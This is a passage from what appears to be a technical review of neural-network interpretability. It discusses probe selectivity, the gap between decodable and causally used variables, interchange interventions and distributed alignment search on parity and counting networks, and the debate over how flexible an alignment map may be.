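The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

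*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but this inference is hasty because selectivity also depends on the control task. In the parity network, a linear probe can fit any labels for the three states the network reaches, so a control task that labels those states at random gives a selectivity of 0. If the control task instead gives a random label to each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, the probe gets about 52%, little better than guessing, and selectivity is 48 points. The probe and the network are the same in both cases, but only the second control shows that the state has discarded nearly everything about the string except its parity.

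Others have criticised the design of control tasks more directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task hardly resembles the linguistic task, because the best model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested its own method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may help a probe learn labels even when they are random.

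An alternative is to score probes by minimum description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) includes the probe's complexity in the score, so a probe that memorises scores worse and the probe's size needs less tuning.

Another approach is to design a control that tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control by about 0.28 and 0.26 on average for the two models tested, on a scale where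 guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

An untrained network is also a useful baseline. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) read one input bit with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained feedforward network, so the same accuracy after training would not be evidence of learned structure.

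### Variables that can be read but are not used

Even a perfect control cannot establish that the network uses the information a probe decodes. In the two-unit network, a probe can decode the last bit whenever the parity is even, but that bit has no effect on later outputs, which are the same from hidden state (0, 0) as from (2, 1).

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) studied a trained network of 50 units. On each trial, the network received a stimulus with a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue indicating which one to judge. A linear probe could decode the direction of motion just as well when it was irrelevant to the task, which suggests that the network does not filter out irrelevant information.

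Langdon and Engel then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction on trials where motion did matter, and the network's choices barely changed. A push of the same size along another direction clearly shifted the choices towards the matching side. That second direction came from a circuit of eight variables that they had fitted to the network's activity and outputs together. In this circuit, the cue suppresses the irrelevant stimulus. When they weakened the corresponding connections in the full network, the network became sensitive to the irrelevant stimulus, as the circuit predicted.

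The eight variables were the task's cues, stimuli and choices, so Langdon and Engel had also named them in advance. The mistake came from the method for finding the probe's direction, not from using variables that people had named.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an ordinary linear probe can go wrong in this way. Along each principal direction of the activity (a set of perpendicular directions in which the activity is uncorrelated), the probe's weight is

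weight = covariance with the variable / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is 0. A direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 then gets a weight of 10, while a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets only 0.5. Setting λ/n to 0.01 reduces the first weight to about 0.1 and leaves the second almost unchanged.

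They tested this on a small, non-recurrent transformer for which they could compute the correct output for any value of the variable. The unpenalised probe's reading error was about a fortieth of the penalised probe's. But when they used the probes to change the variable inside the network, the unpenalised probe led to output errors about 100 times as large. For people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, moving the state along the unpenalised probe's direction did not reduce the error, while using the penalised probe roughly halved it.

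*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split in a larger language model. Switching off the features used only by a true-or-false probe flipped 6% of the model's outputs, while switching off those used by both the probe and the model flipped up to 27%.

Probing takes little effort, so its defenders can fairly suggest using a probe first and then testing any variable it finds by intervention, as in swapping experiments on counting networks. Emneby and colleagues also suggest using interventions to choose λ. But a probe is an unreliable filter because it can miss a variable that matters. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some middle-layer activity influenced the count even though a linear probe read it poorly. It also found some final-layer activity that was easy to read but had no influence on the count.

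### Simple variables take up more of the activity

A researcher who doesn't know which variables to test will often start with whatever varies most in the representation, and can miss variables the network has learned. In 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained feedforward networks to report one bit of a 32-bit input and the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, but the single bit explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the parity about 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the single bit, and no visible trace of the parity.

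Variables that are easier to learn often account for more of a network's activity, partly because the network learns them first. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap between it and the easier variable but did not close it. There are also more ways to compute a parity than to copy a bit, so the parity's traces can spread over several patterns of activity. In one family of image networks, however, shape accounted for more of the activity than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

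The two-unit parity network has a similar imbalance without any training. On random bits, the last bit and the previous parity each explain 45% of the variance in its hidden state. The current parity, the only one of the three that affects any later output, explains only 9%.

In the trained networks, too, a low-variance variable could be important. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the reported parity by pushing the hidden state along the parity direction, and this took a much smaller push than flipping the easy bit. This complicates the advice to penalise large probe weights, since a penalty that removes noise in low-variance directions can also remove a low-variance variable that the network uses. It is safer to try several penalties and compare their effects on the outputs than to fix one in advance.

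### Variables that nobody listed

Probing is least able to answer the objection that the list of variables may be incomplete, because a probe tests only for the variables it was trained to predict. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies recurrent networks trained to imitate a process that jumps at random between a few discrete states. The networks slowly accumulated noise and then made fast transitions. A list of the discrete states, which are the obvious variables to look for, would leave out the slow accumulation.

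Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In this extreme case, a system can use a variable systematically even though nobody without the key can read it. They note that the method is too slow for most practical purposes, and pressure to compute efficiently may be why trained networks are usually easier to read.

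They also argue that interventions alone do not solve the problem, because researchers intervene only on variables they have already found. A strong intervention on one variable can hide the effect of a second that normally contributes, making the first appear to be the whole mechanism. They propose describing the system's behaviour completely and checking that the known variables account for all of it.

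For a small network, one can test whether the list of variables is complete by rebuilding the hidden state from those variables alone. If every hidden state in the two-unit network is replaced with the average for its parity, (1, 0.5) for even and (1, 0) for odd, the network still gives the right output and continues correctly on any further bits. Parity accounts for only 9% of the variance, but it is a complete list for predicting outputs.

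Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for such a match in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained to read six symbols and then copy or reverse them. Their variables were the symbols at each of the six positions. To approximate a hidden state, they trained a vector for every symbol and every position, multiplied each symbol's vector with its position's vector, added up the products, and applied a linear map. When they replaced the real hidden state with this approximation, the networks gave the correct output 99.97% of the time, although the approximation missed about 6% of the variation in activity.

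Ordinary linear probes did worse on some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs, even though those networks copied and reversed sequences perfectly and so must have stored every symbol. Reconstructing the state was therefore the better test of whether the list of variables was complete. It worked on tasks where the necessary variables were obvious from the start. On other tasks, a failed reconstruction may mean that a variable is missing or that the variables are combined differently than assumed, and it doesn't show which variable is missing.

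## Causal abstraction tested by swapping parts of the hidden state

Besides a complete list of variables, an algorithm has rules for computing each variable from the others, which determine what would happen if a variable took a different value. The fourth criterion tests for these rules directly by changing part of a network's hidden state and checking whether the network continues as the algorithm would after the same change.

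Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the best case for this criterion in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that implementing an algorithm means responding to interventions as the algorithm does. Earlier accounts required only a mapping under which the steps of a physical system match those of the algorithm, and Searle's wall seems to meet that requirement for the word processor WordStar. But moving the molecules that supposedly store a letter would not take the wall through the states WordStar would go through after an edit.

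Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to be wrong. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and correct outputs aren't enough to meet the conditions either. Changing the hidden state tests whether the network uses the information and whether the state can be wrong. If the state is set to the value for "odd" after an even number of ones, the network should then give the answers that would be right for an odd number.

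### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule (or mechanism) for computing each variable from others. The parity program has an input x(t) and a parity p(t) at every step, with p(0) = 0 and the rule

p(t+1) = p(t) XOR x(t)

An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. If M is a causal model and i is an intervention, M_i is M with i applied, and Run(M_i) is the list of values that all its variables take.

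Causal abstraction is simplest when no variable depends on itself, but a recurrent network's hidden state depends on its own previous value. Unrolling the network in time solves this by treating h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on as separate variables. Each depends only on the state and input one step earlier, and they all share the rule f. The program unrolls in the same way, so p(3) corresponds to h(3).

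Let L be the unrolled network and H the program. An exact transformation has two parts: τ turns values of the network's variables into values of the program's variables, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the program.

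In the parity network, τ computes h1 - 2 h2 at every step. On the input 1, 0, 0, the state is (1, 0) after each bit, so the parity is odd throughout. If the state after the first bit is set to (2, 1) instead, the network then moves to (0, 0) and stays there, and τ gives even parity after every bit. The matching intervention on the program sets p(1) to 0, and the two remaining zeros leave it at 0, so the program's parity matches the parity τ computes from the network.

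A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each program variable has its own group of network variables, the groups do not overlap, and a function of each group gives the value of its program variable. Any remaining network variables can be ignored. For parity, the group for p(t) is h1(t) and h2(t), and the function is h1 - 2 h2. Checking the six transitions between reached states confirms that the parity program is a constructive abstraction of the network. The program is also a constructive abstraction of the second two-unit network, with h1 + h2 as the function.

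If one replaces a network's entire hidden state with the state from another input, the network continues exactly as it would have after that input, so any network that gets parity right on every string passes. The criterion tests how the hidden state is organised only when one swaps part of it and leaves the rest in place.

The swapped part of the hidden state may be a direction rather than a group of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a change of coordinates before the grouping and define implementation relative to a class of permitted changes, such as rotations. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that "causal abstraction" covers several notions of equivalence, including some that let a network encode a variable in a form that only an alignment map reveals.

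### Interchange interventions

An analyst could set a hidden state to any numbers at all, but most would correspond to nothing in the program. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the numbers from another run. The input whose run one changes is the base, and the input that supplies the new values is the source. With a program and an alignment map in hand, the test goes as follows:

1. Pick a base and a source, and a step in each.
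2. In the program, replace the variable's value in the base run with its value in the source run, and work out the outputs that follow.
3. In the network, replace the part of the base's hidden state that stands for the variable with the same part of the source's hidden state, and continue with the rest of the base input.
4. Count a success if the network's outputs match the program's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the number of successes divided by the number of swaps. If the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on such pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy.

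The procedure also assigns a meaning to each value in the network. If the program's parity is 1 on some input, then the state of the corresponding part of the network on that input stands for 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this fails when two inputs leave the part in the same state but the program gives them different values. The program is then not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

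### Swaps in the two-unit parity network

To swap the component of a state along some direction, take the vector u of length 1 in that direction and compute

new state = base + u (u · (source - base))

For parity the direction is (1, -2), so u = (1, -2)/√5. If the base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), the new state is (0.2, -0.4). The readout is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which is odd, matching the program. The next bit returns the network to a state it also reaches without a swap, (1, 0) after a 0 or (2, 1) after a 1, and it continues as though the count had been odd. This works for every base and source because the update and the readout both depend on the hidden state only through h1 - 2 h2.

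Swapping unit 1 alone is less successful. With (0, 0) as the base and (2, 1) as the source, both counts are even, so the program predicts no change. But the network ends up at (2, 0), which no input produces, and outputs 2.

The exact scores below are for random bits, from the second bit onwards. An output counts as right only if it equals the predicted 0 or 1.

| Part swapped | IIA | Swaps that give a state no input produces |
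|---|---|---|
| Component along (1, -2) | 100% | 50% |
| Unit 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Component along (2, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Unit 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The direction (2, 1) is perpendicular to (1, -2), so swapping along it never affects the output. The swap still has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 50%, because the source and the base have the same parity half the time. An IIA therefore means little without the score for a swap that has no effect. Swapping unit 2 scores below this baseline, although the unit's correlation with parity is -0.58. Swapping unit 1 scores only a little above it, even though a nonlinear probe can read parity from that unit perfectly.

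### Learning which directions to swap

The direction (1, -2) is visible in the parity network's weights. In most trained networks one has to search for it, and trying groups of units one after another is slow and can miss directions that cut across units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns a rotation R instead. The swap becomes

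new state = R⁻¹ [(I - D) R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate that stands for the variable and a 0 for every other. The formula rotates both states, exchanges the chosen coordinates and rotates the result back.

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation R to bring the network's outputs after a swap as close as possible to the program's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in methods that train a network to pass the test. The analyst chooses how many coordinates to swap and can then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to the language model Llama, but learns only the directions it swaps instead of a full rotation.

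A two-unit example shows why the rotation matters. The network has to report whether two input bits x1 and x2 are both 1, and its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 x1 - 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the program's variable for the first bit gives it two ones, so it predicts "true". Swapping h1 alone in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 as separate coordinates. Swapping x1 then makes h1 + h2 equal 1.88, and the network answers "true".

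Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained feedforward networks on a harder comparison task. Each input has two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural program has one variable for whether each pair matches. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, whereas a search over groups of units reached no higher than 60%. An alternative program that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the examples used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

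A search this flexible might succeed on any network, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried it on untrained ones. IIA did not rise above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, which gave DAS more random structure to search through. A high score is therefore most convincing when a baseline network of the same size scores low.

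### States that no input produces

The swap along (1, -2) has a perfect IIA, yet half the time it creates a state that no input produces. One such state, (0.2, -0.4), gives a ReLU unit a negative value, which is impossible in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually create a state outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. On a disc of radius 1, for example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

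Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the network processes the difference. The state (0.2, -0.4) differs from the natural odd state (1, 0) by a multiple of (2, 1). The recurrent weights and the readout both map that direction to zero, so the difference vanishes at the next step. Grant, Han and colleagues consider such differences harmless for many claims about a network.

A change to the hidden state can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In a small hand-built ReLU circuit, adding the difference between the average states of classes A and B turned both of the circuit's class-B states into class A. For one of them, however, this worked only by switching on a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the changed state back among the natural class-A states turned the unit off again, and the answer no longer changed. In an extended version of the circuit, the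 same altered state gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a test with too few contexts could have missed the problem.

Their circuit used added averages rather than swaps, but the same thing could happen in an interchange intervention. They recommend reporting how far the altered states differ from natural ones and trying the intervention in varied contexts. They also tested a training penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. On synthetic data, it cut the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The penalty lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because even a small deviation can activate a silent unit.

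### Networks that match a count

The most thorough use of these tests on recurrent networks concerns counting. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained networks to read a number of items, then a trigger symbol, and then to produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. The number ranged from 1 to 20, with 4, 9, 14 and 17 left out of training to test generalisation. There were three versions of the task:

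- Multi-Object: the items are of three kinds, and the response is a separate symbol.
- Single-Object: the items are all the same symbol, and the response is a different one.
- Same-Object: one symbol serves for both the items and the responses.

The study trained five GRUs and five LSTMs on each version, from different random starting points and mostly with 128 hidden units. All exceeded 99% accuracy. The study then compared the networks with two programs. The Up-Down program keeps a single Count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and stops when the Count returns to zero. The Up-Up program keeps a Demo Count of items and a Resp Count of responses, and stops when the two are equal. Both programs also have a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared.

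Suppose the source has read three items, and the base has read one item, the trigger and one response. The base would normally end there. If the source's Count replaces the base's, the Up-Down program predicts three more responses and then the end symbol. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every remaining predictable symbol right. For each alignment, Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained the map on 10,000 swaps and tested it on 1,000 others. In the LSTMs, they joined the memory cell to the visible state before looking for variables.

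| Network and task | Count, rotation | Demo Count, rotation | Count, linear map | Demo Count, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 94.6% | 48.1% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| GRU, Single-Object | 90.8% | 60.6% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| GRU, Same-Object | 37.0% | 25.0% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 99.3% | 54.2% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| LSTM, Single-Object | 98.9% | 40.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
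| LSTM, Same-Object | 95.8% | 86.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

With rotations, the Up-Down program fits the Multi-Object networks well, but the Up-Up program does not. This agrees with a plot of one Multi-Object GRU's states, which move along a line as items arrive, jump sideways at the trigger, and then return along a parallel line.

The GRUs trained on the Same-Object task are the exception. That task differs from the Single-Object task only in the response symbol, yet the IIA for the Count drops from 90.8% to 37.0%. The IIA for Phase is also about 37%, so the rotated swaps did worse than leaving the hidden state unchanged. An unchanged state would score about 50%, because items and responses are equally common and the source and the base are therefore in the same phase about half the time.

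In a plot of one of these GRUs, the state jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger and then moves in the same direction as before, with a step size that depends on the number of items. This is probably because the same symbol has to raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterwards, so the network cannot give each symbol a fixed direction of movement. The LSTMs had the same task and still scored 95.8%, so the task alone does not explain the result.

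The study also shows that the activity of single units can be misleading. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the Count, and anyone looking at their activity would probably have labelled them counters. But swapping both together gave an IIA of only 39.9%, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

Although swaps succeeded in a Multi-Object GRU, errors became more common as the counts grew and as the source and base counts moved further apart. A program that adds and subtracts 1 would be as reliable at 18 as at 3, so Grant, Goodman and McClelland call the network's variables "graded", or symbol-like. One possible cause is that the network gets more practice with small numbers, because it passes through them whenever it counts to larger ones. The swaps used to train the rotation also contained more small counts than large ones, so some of the errors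 may come from the rotation rather than the network.

GRUs with more hidden units tended to have higher IIA. Grant, Goodman and McClelland suspect that the directions for different variables are more likely to be perpendicular in a larger space. IIA and task accuracy rose at about the same time during training, so there was no sign that the networks first learned separate solutions for different numbers and unified them later.

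The test can also distinguish between networks whose outputs are equally good. Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained two-layer transformers, which can look back at all earlier symbols instead of relying on a hidden state, on the Multi-Object task. The IIA for the Count was only 11 to 13%. When they replaced the whole state after the first layer of one type of transformer, its outputs continued as before in 96% of trials. These networks recompute the answer at every step, so they have no running count to swap.

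### Why two programs fit the same network

To understand the Same-Object GRUs, Grant, Goodman and McClelland allowed any invertible linear map plus a constant in place of the rotation. Accuracy then exceeded 99% for Count and Phase, but it also exceeded 95% for the Up-Up program's Demo Count and Resp Count. In the Multi-Object GRUs, accuracy for the Up-Up variables reached about 92%.

The linear map helps because a rotation can separate two variables cleanly only if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose a hidden state has two units and equals

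h = Count × (1, 0) + Phase × (1, 1)

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, h1 = Count + Phase and h2 = Phase. A base with a Count of 2 and a Phase of 0 has the state (2, 0), and a source with a Count of 5 and a Phase of 1 has the state (6, 1). Swapping the source's first coordinate into the base gives (6, 0), which has a Count of 6 instead of 5 because h1 also includes the source's Phase. Swapping the component along (1, -1) gives the right Count but changes the Phase to -1.5. A linear map can use h1 - h2 for the Count and h2 for the Phase, and swapping the Count then gives (5, 0), which has the right Count and keeps the base's Phase.

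The same freedom lets both programs fit, because the Count is the Demo Count minus the Resp Count. Suppose a network stores the Demo Count and the Resp Count, with 5 items and 2 responses in the base and 4 items and 3 responses in the source. Swapping in the source's Demo Count gives 4 items and 2 responses, so two responses remain, as the Up-Up program predicts. The analyst can also describe the same state by the Count and the Resp Count. Swapping in the source's Count gives a Count of 1 and leaves the Resp Count at 2, so one response remains, as the Up-Down program predicts. Both swaps succeed on the same network, and each description is an invertible linear function of the other.

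This works only if the network stores more than the Count. A state that held just the Count and Phase would be the same after 5 items and 3 responses as after 4 items and 2 responses, and no map could recover the Demo Count from it. So the high scores for the Up-Up program suggest that the hidden states keep most of the information about both totals, although the task needs only the difference.

A linear map does not automatically give a program a high score. After plotting the Same-Object GRU, Grant, Goodman and McClelland wrote a third program, Increment-Up. After the trigger, it moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the number of items, and stops at the end. It resembles the plot better than the other two programs do, but its IIA was 58.1% with a rotation. With a linear map it reached 89.4% on the Same-Object task and 72.2% on the Multi-Object task, still well below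 Up-Down. These figures come from one network per task.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland rightly conclude from the scores that one can recover a Count and a Phase from the Same-Object GRUs with a linear map and use them to control the network. They do not conclude that these GRUs have the two variables in the way that the Multi-Object GRUs do. One can rely on either program to change how many responses the network gives, but needs further evidence to know which program the network runs.

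### What a pass establishes

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable means that all possible swaps have the same effect in the network and the program. With few enough inputs, one can test every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did this for a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, which are needed to swap both variables at once. Agreement on all of these combinations proves that the swaps have the same effect for those inputs, without relying on a sample.

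Scores below 100% are harder to interpret. An IIA of 95% could come from rare errors spread evenly over all swaps, or from a program that works for small counts and often fails for large ones. The graded errors in the counting networks are closer to the second case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction in a way that allows summaries other than the average, and earlier work used the largest disagreement. A breakdown by the values swapped is more useful than the average or the largest disagreement for evaluating a claim that a network runs a program.

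A variable can also get a perfect score when the part of the state being tested holds finer variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the language model BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The task was to decide whether one sentence implies the other. A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split the same part of the state into two pieces, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had apparently stored the two words but not yet the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same check gave an IIA of only about 50%, which is much better evidence that this network had stored the relation itself.

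IIA also cannot test whether a component encodes a variable that has no effect on the output. Suppose we add the last bit to the parity program as a variable that influences nothing, and align it with the component along (2, 1). Swapping this component never changes the output, which matches the program, so the IIA is 100%. Yet the component is the same after the input 1 as after 1, 0, although the last bits differ. The full definition of an exact transformation would reject this alignment because τ must also give the correct last bit, but IIA compares only outputs.

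As with probes, researchers must name the variables first, and they usually need the full program too, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. A failed test may therefore mean that the network has no such organisation, that the analyst tried the wrong program, or that the permitted maps were too simple, as they were for the Same-Object GRUs.

A network that passes the swap test on some inputs may not pass it on new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even complicated mappings as implementations, but they argue that not every implementation explains much. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do in untried cases, which depends on whether the network applies the same algorithm to new inputs. The swaps in the counting study used numbers up to 20, so they don't show what the networks would do with 30.

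The result also depends on which maps are permitted. With rotations, one counting program did best in most of the networks, while with linear maps two programs passed and a third failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that any algorithm can pass if the map is unrestricted.

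## How much freedom the analyst's map may have

All four criteria use some kind of map to connect the network to a description. Extraction assigns hidden states to the states of an automaton, a search for modules may rotate the hidden state before grouping it, a probe turns the state into a variable, and a swap test needs an alignment map. A map with too much freedom can supply the structure itself, while an overly strict one can miss structure that is there. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow, and this disagreement predates the study of trained networks.

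### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system, such as a rock, is exposed to outside influences that keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, traces the argument to an appendix of Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*.

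Suppose the parity machine reads 1, 1, 0, 1 over four seconds and goes through the states Odd, Even, Even, Odd. In that time, a rock goes through the total states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "Odd" means "r1 or r4" and "Even" means "r2 or r3", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. Putnam accepted that a system must also have the right inputs and outputs if the automaton has any. But any system with the right behaviour would still implement every automaton with that behaviour, so a claim about its inner organisation would add nothing to a description of its behaviour.

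Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects the argument and sets stricter conditions for implementation. One is that the transitions must hold counterfactually, including for inputs that never arrived. The labels on the rock fail this condition because they don't determine what state the rock would have been in if the second bit had been 0.

Counterfactuals are not enough, however. A recorder that stores every bit it receives has a different state for each string. An analyst can label each recording "Even" or "Odd", and all the transitions will be right, even for strings the recorder has never received. But it is the analyst who computes the parity, by choosing the labels. Chalmers therefore also requires a match part by part. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, the automaton's state becomes a list of values, each value needs its own part of the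 system, and the parts must affect one another as the values do. This requirement adds nothing for a program with one variable, but a program with two needs two parts that can be changed separately.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. That may matter for theories of mind, but it helps little with a trained network, because we usually want to know what the network would do on other inputs.

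### The theorem about unrestricted maps

Chalmers's condition leaves open what may count as a part. It is demanding if each part must be a group of units, and less so if a part can be a direction in the hidden state. If any invertible function of the hidden state can define the parts, the condition excludes almost nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this under five assumptions:

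- One could number all the possible inputs, as one can with bit strings.
- Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

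Any algorithm for the task then has an alignment map with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give every reached state a new set of coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate on its own identifies the state. This is possible because one can number the reached states, while there are too many real numbers to list. Every coordinate now determines the whole input, and therefore the value of any variable.
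2. List the new combinations of coordinates that swaps can create. One can number these too.
3. For each combination, work out the output that the algorithm predicts. Infinitely many unreached hidden states produce that output, so pick one that is still unused and let it stand for the combination.

After any swap, the network is then in a state chosen in advance because it gives the predicted answer. The map has therefore run the algorithm, and the network has computed only the last step.

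The two-unit parity network is a small example of this. Suppose a program has two variables, A and B. A is 1 if the last bit and the parity before it were both 1, and B is 1 if at least one of them was. The program outputs A XOR B, which is always the right parity. In the network, h2 equals A and h1 - h2 equals B, so the states (h1, h2) that it reaches, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), stand for the (A, B) pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

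But the network computes B - A, not A XOR B. The two agree on these three pairs and differ only when A is 1 and B is 0, which no input produces but a swap can. With (0, 0) as the base and (2, 1) as the source, swapping A gives the state (1, 1), where the readout is -1 but the program predicts 1. This mismatch occurs in one out of 16 swaps on random bits, so the IIA for A is 93.75%. No other linear map gets every swap right.

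With one change, a free map reaches 100%, so every swap agrees with a program that the network does not run. The change is to exchange the labels of (1, 1) and (3, 1), so that (3, 1) stands for A = 1 and B = 0. The readout at (3, 1) is 1, and the network continues from there as it would after an odd count.

This network breaks the second assumption, since infinitely many strings share its three states. Even an unrestricted map therefore can't recover some facts about the string, such as the number of ones, because the network is at (0, 0) both before reading anything and after reading 1, 1, 0. This makes a network that merges its histories harder to misread than one that keeps them apart. But in a trained network the merged states may be only very close together rather than identical, and an unrestricted map can use any difference, however small.

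An analyst can also set two stricter requirements for recurrent networks. First, the proof allows a different map for each layer, or each time step in an unrolled network, but the analyst can require the same map for all steps. Second, if the network keeps reading after the swap, the chosen state must give the right outputs for every continuation, which is harder than giving one right answer.

### Swaps that succeed in untrained networks

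The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested whether training can find one, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had used when they first tried rotations, the network compares two pairs of objects. In a trained three-layer network, the IIA of a program with one variable per pair dropped in the third layer when the map was a rotation, but was nearly perfect in every layer when the map was a reversible network. An analyst who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer represented these variables.

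The most complex map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. But it reached only about 50% for a program that stores the identity of the first object, even on the trained network. Further tests suggested that the network did encode the identity and that the map was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard take such failures as a sign of how complicated and contrived the necessary maps can be.

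The other task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The program has one variable, which records the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task, but models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Using the same input as source and base is a simple way to detect such results, because no map can then correct an untrained network's answers. Reports of IIA should therefore include the network's ordinary accuracy.

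The complexity of the map was more informative than the best score. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later. Rotations came close to perfect only towards the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Simpler maps also gradually caught up during training in the comparison task.

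The paper presents the claim that training gave the model a linear variable as an intuition that it cannot justify formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

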